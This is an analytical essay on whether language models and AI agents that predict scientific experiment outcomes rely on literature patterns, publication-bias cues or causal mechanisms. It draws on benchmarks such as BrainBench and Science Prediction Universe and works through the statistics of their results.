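If models and experts reasoned about experiments in similar ways, they should find the same items difficult. Luo and colleagues ranked the 200 items by difficulty for each model and for the experts. The model rankings were based on how much lower the true abstract's perplexity was than the altered one's, and the expert ranking on the share of correct answers. Two models' rankings correlated 0.75 on average, compared with 0.15 for a model's ranking and the experts'.

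Even models from different developers produced similar rankings. The correlation was 0.77 between the rankings of Galactica-120B, a model built for science, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller general model. This suggests that the models rely on similar information, which many experts either lack or don't use.

Both correlations are hard to interpret because the models' rankings depend partly on the form of the items. An abstract with more edits, or with edits to rarer words, may produce a larger perplexity gap in every model, whatever each one has learned about the brain. That would raise the correlation between models without being evidence of how they predict.

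The correlation with experts is probably too low because the experts' ranking is very noisy. They gave 1,011 answers, about five per item. If 60% of neuroscientists would get an item right, a random five of them will score either 40% or 80% about half the time. If the true difficulty of the items for experts had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, this noise would lower any measured correlation by about 40%, and the real figure would be about 0.25 rather than 0.15. On 100 extra items written by GPT-4, Luo and colleagues found correlations of 0.83 between models and 0.27 between models and experts.

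After these corrections, models and experts still seem to find different items hard. Many experts were answering outside their specialty, so an item could be hard for them simply because few of them knew the topic. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts reason about mechanisms while models match patterns. A better comparison would give every item to several specialists in its topic and measure how well they agreed. If the specialists' difficulty rankings correlated 0.3 with one another, a correlation of 0.25 with the models' rankings would look quite high.

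### Would step-by-step reasoning help?

Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience relies more on noisy signals than on deduction. They conjecture, so far without testing it, that models would therefore do no better on BrainBench if they reasoned step by step before answering.

Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of such models, lists BrainBench among its neuroscience tests but reports that no work directly evaluates the reasoning steps of neuroscience models. The closest evidence on the conjecture comes from machine learning.

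*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* had models predict how much a proposed change would alter a system's score, and varied how much the models reasoned first. It measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 0 if the predictions don't track the results at all and 1 if they track them perfectly.

| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
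| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Two weaker models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, gained little or nothing. The three stronger models also did worse when they saw only a description of each idea, without the code for the change, although most of these differences were within the margin of error. A model that relied only on how well similar ideas usually work would do about as well without the code.

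Results are more mixed when models forecast which of two research ideas will do better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that reasoning improved Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. GPT-5 also improved, but each increase in reasoning helped less. Asking Llama 3.1, which has no special training in reasoning, to think step by step lowered its accuracy by about 3 points on one set of ideas, though reasoning raised it by more than 20 points on another.

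The same paper reports results for versions of Qwen3 trained on the outcomes of past comparisons. A version trained to answer directly scored 63% on a separate test, and versions trained to reason first scored between 56% and 67%. Most of the forecasting ability therefore seems to have come from learning how earlier comparisons turned out, with reasoning adding a little at best.

These results make the conjecture less plausible as a general claim about science, but they don't refute it for neuroscience. The code for a machine-learning experiment is available to the model, and a careful reader can sometimes deduce from it that a change will fail, but nobody has equivalent code for a mouse's brain. Luo and colleagues themselves expected the value of patterns to vary by field, with mathematics depending more on deduction.

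A proper test of the conjecture in neuroscience would need new items, since current models have probably been trained on the 2023 abstracts or papers that cite them. It would also need to ask the same model the same questions in words, with and without time to reason. Comparing a reasoning model's written answers with another model's perplexities would not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the question format.

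The outcome would be informative but not decisive. A model might use the extra time to recall more similar studies, which would improve its predictions without any deduction. Or it might have learned a mechanism so well that it could apply the mechanism without writing anything down.

### What a pattern in the literature can contain

Comparing scores with guessing gives a rough estimate of how much patterns explain. The large GPT-2, which is smaller than the main models and was trained only on neuroscience papers, scores 22 percentage points above chance. The main models score about 31 points above chance, so GPT-2 achieves about 70% of their advantage. If a model that small can learn only patterns, then patterns are enough to produce at least that share of the advantage.

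The experiments give good reason to doubt that the small models reason as neuroscientists do. A model with 124 million parameters is poor at reasoning of any kind, and a backward model starts from the conclusion. But these models may still have learned something about the brain. The smallest was trained on about ten tokens per parameter, which leaves little room to store papers word for word. To predict text well, such a model has to find regularities that hold across many papers, and some of those exist because of how brains work.

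If silencing certain amygdala cells reduces fear, a model that learns from papers to predict less freezing has learned something true about the brain. But a model that predicts positive results because journals prefer them would predict them whatever the cells did. Even the first model would understand only a little by the working definition, unless it could also answer questions that the papers had not answered.

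The gap between 72% and 81% is also unexplained. Larger models may have learned more patterns from more text, including rarer ones that a small model doesn't have the capacity to learn. Or they may have learned a different kind of thing, such as a mechanism that covers several patterns at once. An average score cannot distinguish these possibilities, and none of the experiments with small models directly tests them.

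Small models make another test practical. Researchers could remove every paper on the amygdala from the training data, train a new model, and test it on amygdala items. If its accuracy fell sharply, the original model had been relying on close precedents. If its accuracy stayed high, the original model had been using regularities from elsewhere in neuroscience, which might be general facts about brains or general habits of neuroscientists. Luo and colleagues plan a related experiment, in which they will add psychology papers to the training data to see whether predictions about the brain improve.

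## How much comes from the way studies are selected and written up?

Some regularities in neuroscience papers come from how neuroscientists choose, publish and describe their studies, not from how brains work. A model that learns them can score higher on a test of outcome prediction without learning anything about brains.

### A rule that needs no knowledge of the subject

Psychologists have measured how strongly journals favor results that support a hypothesis. For a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

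A predictor that always answers "the hypothesis is confirmed" would therefore score 96% on the ordinary papers and 44% on the registered reports, with no knowledge of psychology. A specialist who predicted 75% of studies of either kind correctly would score 21 points lower than this predictor on the ordinary papers and 31 points higher on the registered reports. Training a model on ordinary papers strongly favors learning to predict confirmation every time before learning anything else, because that rule removes most of the errors at once.

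Psychologists are not simply good at choosing true hypotheses. As Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology*, the field combines very high rates of positive results with notoriously low statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. If a share $\pi$ of hypotheses are true, studies have power $w$, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive by chance, the share of positive results is

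$$\pi w + 0.05\,(1-\pi).$$

If studies have a power of 0.8, the share of positive results cannot exceed 80%, even if every hypothesis is true. The 44% in registered reports is what one would expect if about half of the hypotheses were true. To turn 44% into 96% by selection alone, journals would have to publish every positive result and only about one in thirty of the others. Scheel lists other practices that probably contribute, such as p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

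Researchers might choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for rechecking findings they doubt, which could explain part of the difference without bias. Scheel and colleagues discuss several explanations and consider reduced bias a plausible one. Whatever the reason, the rule works less than half as well on registered reports.

The problem goes beyond psychology. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites an analysis of over 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which more than 80% of those published after 1999 reported positive results. The paper claims that language models inherit this bias, but it reports no results from the two experiments it proposes. One is the clinical-trial test. In the other, a model would forecast trials after reading about related ones. The paper predicts that records of successful trials alone would make the forecasts worse, and that records of failed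 trials would help only if someone had classified why each one failed.

The rule does not apply directly to BrainBench, because both versions of an abstract can report a positive finding, such as "froze less" and "froze more". Favoring positive results helps only if the model can identify which finding the researchers hoped for.

### Where the text gives the result away

Scheel's list includes HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. A team that finds less freezing in its mice may claim it expected this, and open the paper with earlier work on how the amygdala forms fear memories. If the mice had frozen more, the same team might have opened with work on cells that restrain fear. If an editor reverses the result but keeps the opening, the opening is still a clue to the original result.

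Descriptions of methods can also give away the result. Suppose that an abstract mentions a follow-up experiment in which the team reactivated the silenced cells to see whether the memory returned. That experiment would make sense only if silencing the cells had impaired the memory, so the mice must have frozen less. A careful editor would catch a clue this obvious. But papers generally leave out the doses, timings and follow-ups that produced nothing useful, so even an ordinary detail is weak evidence that the procedure worked.

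The altered answers are another source of cues. The researchers wrote the original abstract to describe what they found, whereas someone else edited the altered one to make it false. Awkward phrasing raises perplexity regardless of its content. Luo and colleagues limited this risk by asking for the smallest possible changes, but even small changes can be slightly clumsy.

Language researchers have seen how badly such traces can undermine a test. In a test of natural language inference, a system must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. It implies that there are at least three people on a loading dock, but it neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis that she is selling the sticks to support her family.

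Nobody should be able to answer such a question without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the words and adjacent word pairs in the hypothesis. It classified far more test items correctly than a system that always gave the most common answer. Poliak and colleagues ran a similar test in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that their hypothesis-only models did better than always giving the most common answer on six of ten datasets.

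The cues came from crowd workers, whom researchers had paid to write a hypothesis for each of the three answers in the datasets. The workers saved effort by falling into habits of phrasing. For example, a worker in a hurry can produce a contradiction by adding "not". Systems learned these habits, so a high score did not show that a system could reason from one sentence to another.

*HypoNLI* (2020) describes ways to deal with items whose hypotheses give away the answer. One is to split the test set into these easy items and the remaining hard ones, and compare a model's accuracy on the two. Another is to remove the easy items from the training data.

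The equivalent check for BrainBench would be to train a classifier to tell original from altered sentences without any background or methods. Luo and colleagues' test on the altered sentences alone comes close, but they did not train their models for this task, so the models may have missed cues that a trained classifier would find. The lack of training also makes the main result more reliable, because the models could not have learned the editors' habits from BrainBench items. The risk is greater for a forecaster trained on thousands of items made in the same way as the test.

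### Predicting which findings will hold up

Psychologists also use the text of papers to predict replication, meaning whether a repeat of a study will find the same effect. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* reports that deep learning systems could predict this with 68% accuracy from the original article alone. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) reports 70% accuracy for statistical models, about the same as the combined bets of other scientists in prediction markets.

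A paper's text can help predict whether its findings will replicate because it describes the topic and method, and some topics and methods produce more reliable findings than others. But the text also reflects its authors' writing style. Youyou and colleagues trained a model on the text of 388 studies with known replication outcomes and used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) re-examined the model in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* and found duplicate papers in the training data. They also found that the model's predictions correlated with features that do not cause findings to replicate, such as language style.

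Predicting replication is easier in one way than predicting a new result, because the article already states what the first study found. The correlation with style shows that the assessments of a model trained to judge studies can depend partly on how the studies are written, but it does not show that style made the predictions more accurate.

Another approach does not use the article's prose. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four language models answer the questions from 14 psychology studies as if they were participants, then checked whether each model's answers showed the effect the original study had reported. In an earlier project with human participants, nine of the 14 effects had replicated.

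The best of the results that Saynova and colleagues highlight was an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of effects a model confirms that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real effects it confirms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Predicting that every effect will replicate gives a precision of 9/14 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 78%. The best of these models did no better by this measure. That blanket prediction is wrong about all five failures, while the models confirmed few or none of them but missed many real effects. They confirmed so few effects partly as an artefact, because a model that gave nearly the same answer every time was counted as showing no effect.

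### All-or-nothing accuracy on field experiments

A field experiment tests an intervention in ordinary life, for example by giving housing vouchers to some families but not others. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, collected 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers on field experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, they described the experiment to OpenAI's GPT models and asked them to choose between the real conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that there was no relationship. They repeated each question 20 times. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 78% of the time when it first listed the factors that should decide the answer.

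The model's average accuracy was 78%, but its accuracy was close to 100% on 71% of the conclusions and close to 0% on another 18%. If each attempt had independently had a 78% chance of being right, only about 15% of conclusions would have reached 90% accuracy, and almost none would have fallen to 10%. So the model consistently predicted the same result for almost every experiment, and asking again did not help when that prediction was wrong.

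A rule such as "the intervention worked as its designers hoped" would produce this pattern, because it would always be right about experiments that met expectations and always wrong about the rest. Publication bias could also raise accuracy. If journals rarely publish findings of no effect, a model can ignore that option and raise its chance of guessing correctly from a third to about a half. But a model with a mostly correct causal picture of human behaviour would also be consistently right about most experiments and consistently wrong about some.

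One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the 18% are mainly experiments that disappointed or surprised the people who ran them. Chen and colleagues instead sorted the conclusions by topic and emotional tone, and they suggest that models struggle with complex social issues such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas. But topic and tone together explained at most 8% of the variation in accuracy for any model. For GPT-4o in its most accurate setting, they explained about 2%, which could easily be chance. If the failures have something in common, it is probably not topic or tone.

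Accuracy was higher on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year, although GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against memorisation, but it is only moderate evidence because economists often circulate drafts long before publication. It is also no evidence against the model using cues from how studies are selected and written up, since journals and authors had the same habits in 2024 as before.

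The wording of the options could also have helped. Another language model, Claude, wrote the two false conclusions, and the "no relationship" statements may have had a recognisable form. Running the test with the three options and no description of the experiment would show how much this mattered.

### Length, recency and wording

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* includes some of the most direct tests for cues, run on models that predict which of two machine-learning ideas will do better. A version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 77% after training on past comparisons, while GPT-5 scored 61%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

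The paper checks four possible shortcuts, including the order, length and wording of the ideas. Order mattered little, since trained models chose the same idea more than 85% of the time when the two were swapped. The paper also reports that the models were robust to length, based on a comparison of pairs where the longer description won with pairs where it lost. To test wording, another language model rephrased the winning idea in each pair, and accuracy barely changed.

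The results for recency are less reassuring. On the easiest pairs, all but one of the trained models were markedly more accurate when the newer idea had won. The paper suggests that the data were unbalanced and that newer ideas are often stronger. The test included only 91 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The descriptions contained no dates, but a model can guess an idea's age from the techniques it mentions. Some of the explanations that one trained model gave for its choices described an idea as "more recent".

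Some cues, such as recency, are hard to classify as facts about the field or effects of publication. Newer methods often win because researchers learn from older ones, but also because a new method that scores badly is less likely to become a paper. A forecaster that always prefers the newer idea benefits from both, but it couldn't help a researcher choose between two ideas of the same age.

The paraphrasing test also doesn't rule out clues in the choice of details. A language model wrote all the descriptions from papers that included the results, so the outcome could have influenced which details it chose, even though people checked the test items and removed any stated outcomes. If a small adjustment turned out to be crucial, the paper will discuss it at length, so the description will probably mention it, and so will a paraphrase.

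The version trained to answer directly fell from 77% to 46% on ideas from fields other than language processing. GPT-5 fell from 61% to 46%, so about half of the trained model's drop probably reflects harder questions. The rest of the drop suggests that much of what the trained model had learned applied only to the kind of comparison it had trained on. It might have learned real knowledge of language processing or become familiar with how the dataset describes winners.

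### Evidence without prose

A dataset can remove most of these cues by design. Igoe, Grand and colleagues introduced a biology test in which every hypothesis and piece of evidence follows a fixed format (*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, October 2026). In one of its three parts, a typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each one states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The other two parts concern genes that cancer cells need to survive and genetic variants linked to human traits.

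Exactly half of the hypotheses in the test are true, so a model gains nothing from assuming that most are. The test includes no introductions that could be slanted, and no signs of what the authors hoped to find. It therefore measures how well models weigh evidence, not whether persuasive writing would sway them. Igoe and colleagues suggest that future work study the effect of methodological notes, conflicts of interest and authors' affiliations.

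Without those cues, Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. So these models can predict biological results without relying on framing. Much of this ability may come from precedent, since the evidence includes closely related experiments.

The models' probabilities were much less useful than their rankings. Neither model had a significantly better Brier score than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Both models tended to state probabilities that were too low. One would expect a model that had absorbed publication bias to state probabilities that were too high, but this result does not rule out such bias. Most drugs do not affect most genes, so a low starting estimate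 would be sensible outside a test with balanced answers.

The models also overreacted to individual results, and the order of the evidence affected their answers. All of them gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work through the same mechanism. Training on the task helped considerably. The most accurate trained model ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.177. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of the three areas and tested it on the third, its probabilities were still reasonable, but it lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones.

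### Survey experiments that nobody had published

The best evidence that accurate prediction does not require cues comes from social science. A 2026 study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 experimental effects in total. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. The economist Steve Bickley discusses the study in a commentary.

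Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary respondent, the message real participants had read, and the survey question, and had it estimate how that respondent would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary respondents and each version of the message to get a predicted effect, such as how far a message would shift support for a policy. The predictions correlated 0.85 with the real effects, about as well as the pooled forecasts of human participants did.

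This method avoids most of the cues described above. GPT-4 received the same material as the participants, with no abstract, stated hypothesis or list of follow-up experiments. Always predicting that the message works would not help either, because identical predictions have no correlation with the results. The correlations also remained high for experiments that were unpublished and not online when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot have been recalling them.

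A high correlation can still exaggerate how much a predictor knows. Suppose that effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that a predictor gets the direction of every effect right but knows nothing about its size. If $x$ is the true effect, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{E|x|}{\sqrt{E[x^2]}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80.$$

If 10% of the directions are wrong at random, the correlation falls to 0.64. A correlation of 0.85 would therefore also require some knowledge of effect sizes, but knowing the directions could account for most of it. The direction is often easy to guess from the message, since an argument for a policy is likely to increase support for it.

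Another set of experiments fits this suspicion. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions with the same goal. Most of these interventions presumably have effects in the same direction, so a predictor has to judge which effects are larger. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results than in the other experiments, though still about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

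The message is the treatment, and it affects people through what it says. Someone who guesses the direction of the effect from the message is therefore using information about the cause rather than a framing cue. GPT-4's knowledge of people may be no deeper than common sense, but in this field common sense includes some knowledge of the subject.

A simple habit like assuming that studies succeed also does not explain why newer models predict so much better than older ones. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for those of 119 experts, and only 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had also learned from a literature full of positive results, which evidently was not enough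 to make its forecasts accurate. The paper's claim that accurate forecasts "imply a deep understanding of real-world phenomena" goes further than these figures support.

### Why the predicted effects were too large

GPT-4 ranked the effects in the survey experiments well but, as Bickley notes, estimated them at about twice their real size. This error does not lower the correlation between predicted and actual effects. If the true effects of three messages are 2, 4 and 6 points, predictions of 4, 8 and 12 correlate perfectly with them.

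Publication bias may explain part of why AI systems exaggerate experimental effects. Original reports tend to find larger effects than replications do, so a model that has learned from them might overestimate the effect of every treatment. But *LLMs in the Lab* describes a comparison in which several AI systems simulated the same experiments and exaggerated by different amounts. Gemini consistently overestimated the effects, while Perplexity came closest to the human data. These systems presumably learned from much the same literature, so its biases are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

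The simulation method can also inflate effects. To make studies comparable, researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them. If a message raises the average answer by 0.2 points and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standardised effect is 0.2. If simulated people agree so closely that their standard deviation is 0.25, the same difference gives a standardised effect of 0.8. When Saynova and colleagues set their models to vary their answers little, some standardised effects exceeded 4 and one reached 21.6, whereas none in the human replication project exceeded 2. This explanation does not apply to effects measured in raw points.

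Inattention might explain some of the exaggeration in GPT-4's predictions, measured in raw points. A simulated participant processes every word of a message, but many real participants skim. If half the real participants took in nothing, every effect would be half as large, and the ranking of effects would stay the same. GPT-4's predictions would then be roughly right for people who read the messages, but too large for a survey sample in which many people don't.

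So the exaggeration is poor evidence that GPT-4 relied on cues, but it does count against understanding in the working sense, because anyone deciding whether to use a message needs to know how large its effect would be. Halving the predictions would correct the average error in these experiments, but the same correction may not work for a different population or kind of treatment.

### How to isolate the cues

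Registered reports would make a good test set for outcome prediction. Researchers write the introduction and methods before they know the result, so the result cannot influence the wording or the journal's decision to publish. A predictor should have to beat the better of two simple rules: always predict that the hypothesis is confirmed, or always predict that it is not. On the 71 reports that Scheel and colleagues examined, the second rule is better and scores 56%. With so few reports, a predictor would need to score about 68% to be clearly better than that.

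For ordinary papers, testers can rewrite every study in a neutral template, as Tu and colleagues do in *Science Prediction Universe*. A template for the mouse experiment would list the cells, drug, dose, timing and measurement, and omit the researchers' reasons for expecting a result. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have contained cues, or the template may have left out facts that matter. Specialists who have seen neither version could check for missing facts by listing what they would need to know to predict the result. Even with a template, a predictor can still infer that somebody thought the experiment was worth running.

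Question-only baselines, like those used for language inference, would show how much the answers reveal without the study description. Testers should train a classifier on the answers alone, which is more thorough than hiding the description from an existing model. For a perplexity test, they could also have an editor rephrase the true version as heavily as the false one, so that both depart equally from the original wording.

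A tester can also reverse the stated hypothesis. For example, the tester could rewrite the mouse abstract so that the team expected silencing the cells to increase freezing, leaving every fact about the cells and the drug unchanged. A predictor that had learned to agree with the team's hypothesis would switch its answer from "less" to "more", while one that relied only on those facts would still answer "less".

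Switching would not always be a mistake. Researchers usually have reasons for their expectations, and 96% of ordinary psychology papers confirm their first hypothesis, so it is sensible to predict the result the authors expect. To find out why the model switched, the tester could repeat the question and add that the study is a registered report. The model should now give the authors' hypothesis much less weight if its earlier answer took account of how journals select papers, but would stay with that hypothesis if it had only learned to repeat what authors expect.

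## Do the predictions follow the mechanism that produces the result?

A predictor that doesn't need framing cues may still rely on patterns in the literature instead of a causal model. The difference matters when the usual pattern fails, for example when a reaction works best at an intermediate temperature instead of the highest one. Recent benchmarks include many such cases. Today's AI agents also leave a record of their calculations, so researchers can check what a prediction was based on.

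### Ranking experiments by their results

Science Prediction Universe (Tu and colleagues, November 2026) contains 116 tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Each task describes a group of laboratory experiments, and an AI agent has to rank them by a measured result, such as reaction yield. The agent has up to eight hours and can search the web, install scientific software and run simulations, but it must not look up the study or the results of similar experiments. The tasks include 100 drawn from papers published since January 2025 and 16 based on unpublished experiments, whose results no model could have learned in training or found online.

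The score for a ranking of $n$ experiments is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the predicted and measured rank of experiment $i$. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. With four experiments, a ranking that is correct except for two swapped neighbours scores $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

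Tu and colleagues tested thirteen agents built on twelve models, running GPT-6 Astra at two levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 0.478, but a biological-risk filter stopped it on 56 of the 100 public tasks, so its score covers only the other 44. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431 at medium effort. The median run scored 0.40, which corresponds to ordering about 64% of pairs of experiments correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The paper reports no scores for human specialists.

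Twelve of the thirteen agents ranked the unpublished experiments significantly better than chance. The exception, Claude Fable 5.1, had valid scores on only two of the experiments. Because the experiments were unpublished, neither memorised results nor journals' preference for positive findings can explain this success.

GPT-6 Astra scored no higher at maximum effort than at medium effort, although it typically took almost five times as long over a task. It spent much of that time revising a first ranking that was already as accurate as the final one. If the agents had good causal models and only lacked the time to work out the consequences, the longer runs should have scored higher.

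### Mistakes that the agents share

The agents agreed with one another more than with the measurements. Two agents' rankings correlated at 0.52 on average, while an agent's ranking correlated at 0.33 with the measured order. On one cancer task, eleven agents agreed closely (0.90) but averaged a score of 0.27.

Agents that are partly right will agree somewhat because they are right about some of the same things. If this were the only reason they agreed, two rankings that each correlate 0.33 with the truth would correlate only about $0.33^2 \approx 0.11$ with each other.

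Noisy measurements could in principle explain the rest, because agents that agreed on the true order would then look wrong. Let $a$ be the correlation between an agent's ranking and the true order, and $b$ the correlation between the measured order and the true one. If the agents have nothing in common except the truth, then

$$a^2 = 0.52, \qquad ab = 0.33,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.72$ and $b \approx 0.46$. Only about 21% of the variation in the measured ranks ($b^2$) would then be real. That is hard to believe, since the experts who built the public tasks looked for careful studies and avoided comparisons in which the results were nearly equal. Most of the agreement is probably shared error.

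When experiments differ in a quantity such as temperature or concentration, the agents share a tendency to rank them in order of that quantity, as if the result rose or fell steadily with it. A quarter of their rankings followed that order almost exactly, compared with 11% of the rankings by measured result.

One task concerned six electrodes made of copper and gold in different proportions. The measured order was almost unrelated to the proportions. Eleven agents ranked the electrodes by their proportion of gold, seven in one direction and four in the other, so all eleven scored close to zero. Their disagreement about the direction suggests that they did not know what drove the reaction. GLM-5.3 calculated reaction energies on the surface of each alloy, submitted a ranking with no steady trend, and scored 0.54. That score is weak evidence of insight, because a random ranking of six electrodes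 does as well about one time in seven.

Expecting a trend can be reasonable. If a yield peaks at some intermediate temperature and nobody knows which, ranking by temperature may be the best guess available. Shmueli's argument similarly implies that a simple false model can predict better than a complicated true one. The benchmark also understates how often expecting a trend would work in ordinary laboratory research. Tu and colleagues avoided series that rise or fall steadily with one factor, because an agent could rank those well just by extending the trend. Leaving them out does, however, make the benchmark a better test of whether agents notice when a mechanism breaks the usual pattern.

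The choice of tasks also affects the averages. Tu and colleagues picked 71 of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in pilot runs, so the public averages don't estimate how well agents would predict a typical experiment. The unpublished experiments were chosen without using model scores, and the eleven agents with scores on at least nine of those tasks averaged between 0.21 and 0.41, not very different from the public averages.

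### Ranking by the right quantity

A task on eight light-emitting molecules gives some of the most direct evidence about mechanism. The agents had to rank the molecules by quantum yield, the share of excited molecules that give off light. A molecule that has absorbed light can lose the energy by emitting light, at a rate $k_r$, or in other ways, such as heat, at a combined rate $k_{nr}$. The yield is

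$$\Phi = \frac{k_r}{k_r + k_{nr}}.$$

Suppose molecule A emits light at a rate of 4 and loses energy in other ways at a rate of 12, while the rates for molecule B are 1 and 0.25. A emits four times as fast, but its yield is 25%, compared with 80% for B. Ranking the molecules by emission rate would put their yields in the wrong order.

All thirteen agents ran quantum-chemical calculations lasting roughly five to eight hours. Five of them ranked the molecules by the processes that drain the excited state, and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked mainly by the strength of the emission, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Both groups could do the chemistry, but only the first applied it to what the result depended on. Applying it that way is roughly what understanding means under the working definition.

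This is one small task from an analysis of the tasks on which the agents' scores differed most. A random ranking of eight molecules reaches about 0.64 one time in twenty, so the lower scores in the successful group are not impressive on their own. Across all the public tasks, Tu and colleagues found no method that was consistently associated with higher scores. This fits, but doesn't prove, their view that what an agent calculates matters more than which tools it uses.

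The same kind of choice arose in a task on aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target. Binding made the sample dimmer, so the strongest binder gave the lowest reading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash started from that fact and had the highest score of any agent, 0.674. An agent that knew which strands bind best but assumed that binding makes a sample brighter would have ranked them backwards.

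A physical simulation can also calculate the wrong quantity. In another task, agents ranked 271 hydrogels, which are soft, water-filled materials, by the force needed to pull them off glass. One agent calculated how strongly the ingredients stick to silica, the main component of glass, and scored −0.38. The ten agents that scored above 0.5 all got the direction of the main effects of composition right. A rough rule about composition therefore predicted the ranking better than a detailed calculation of adhesion to silica, which did not govern the result.

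Two of the unpublished tasks used solutions of a lithium salt in various solvents. In one, the agents ranked the solutions by how well they conduct electricity, and all thirteen agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95. In the other, the agents ranked the solutions by electrochemical window, the range of voltages a solution withstands before it starts to react. The twelve agents with valid scores got between −0.55 and 0.07.

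Conductivity depends largely on how easily ions move through the solvent and how well the solvent separates them, and chemists have published the relevant properties of most common solvents. The measured window also depends on reactions at the electrodes and on where the experimenter judges they begin. The agents evidently had a good account of what determines conductivity, or at least a good rule for predicting it, but it did not help them predict the window.

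The low scores may mean only that the agents had no useful idea about the window, not that they held a firm but false theory of it. The scores averaged −0.35, and a random ranking of eight solutions scores that low about one time in five. If the agents' rankings were as similar here as elsewhere, the twelve agents amount to only a few independent attempts.

Even a single model does not always give the same explanation. GPT-6 Astra ranked designs for an underwater adhesive in five runs, with scores from 0.238 to 0.975. Much of the difference came from one group of three designs, which it ranked correctly in two runs and in exactly the reverse order in two others. A specialist with a settled view of what makes the adhesive hold would be unlikely to reverse the ranking from one day to the next.

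### Knowing which results can be predicted

Someone who knows what a result depends on can check whether the description of an experiment specifies those factors. If a drug's effect on freezing depends on the dose, and the description leaves out the dose, a person who understands the drug will realise they can't predict the result. Calibration is therefore some evidence of understanding, even when overall accuracy is low.

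In SciPredict (April 2026), Sehwag and colleagues put 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry to 15 models and to experts in the relevant subfields. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, and the experts' was about 20%. The models' results may be out of date, because the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025.

The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. One question is what happens when experimenters boost or block dopamine signals to two parts of the amygdala while mice unlearn a fear. A correct answer must include seven findings. For example, boosting the signals to the rear part speeds up the unlearning, while boosting them to the front part leads to more freezing. A predictor with an independent 80% chance of getting each finding right would get all seven only 21% of the time. The question also tests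 mechanism better than most two-choice items, because a general rule such as "dopamine helps mice unlearn fear" gives the wrong answer for the front part.

The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

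The experts' good calibration need not come from understanding mechanisms, since knowing that a close precedent exists can also make a predictor well calibrated. Sehwag and colleagues give one expert's answer to a question about a quantity measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert judged the result very predictable and answered 0.4, which was within the accepted range. The expert used theory to set an upper limit of 1, but took the figure itself from an earlier experiment with the same detector.

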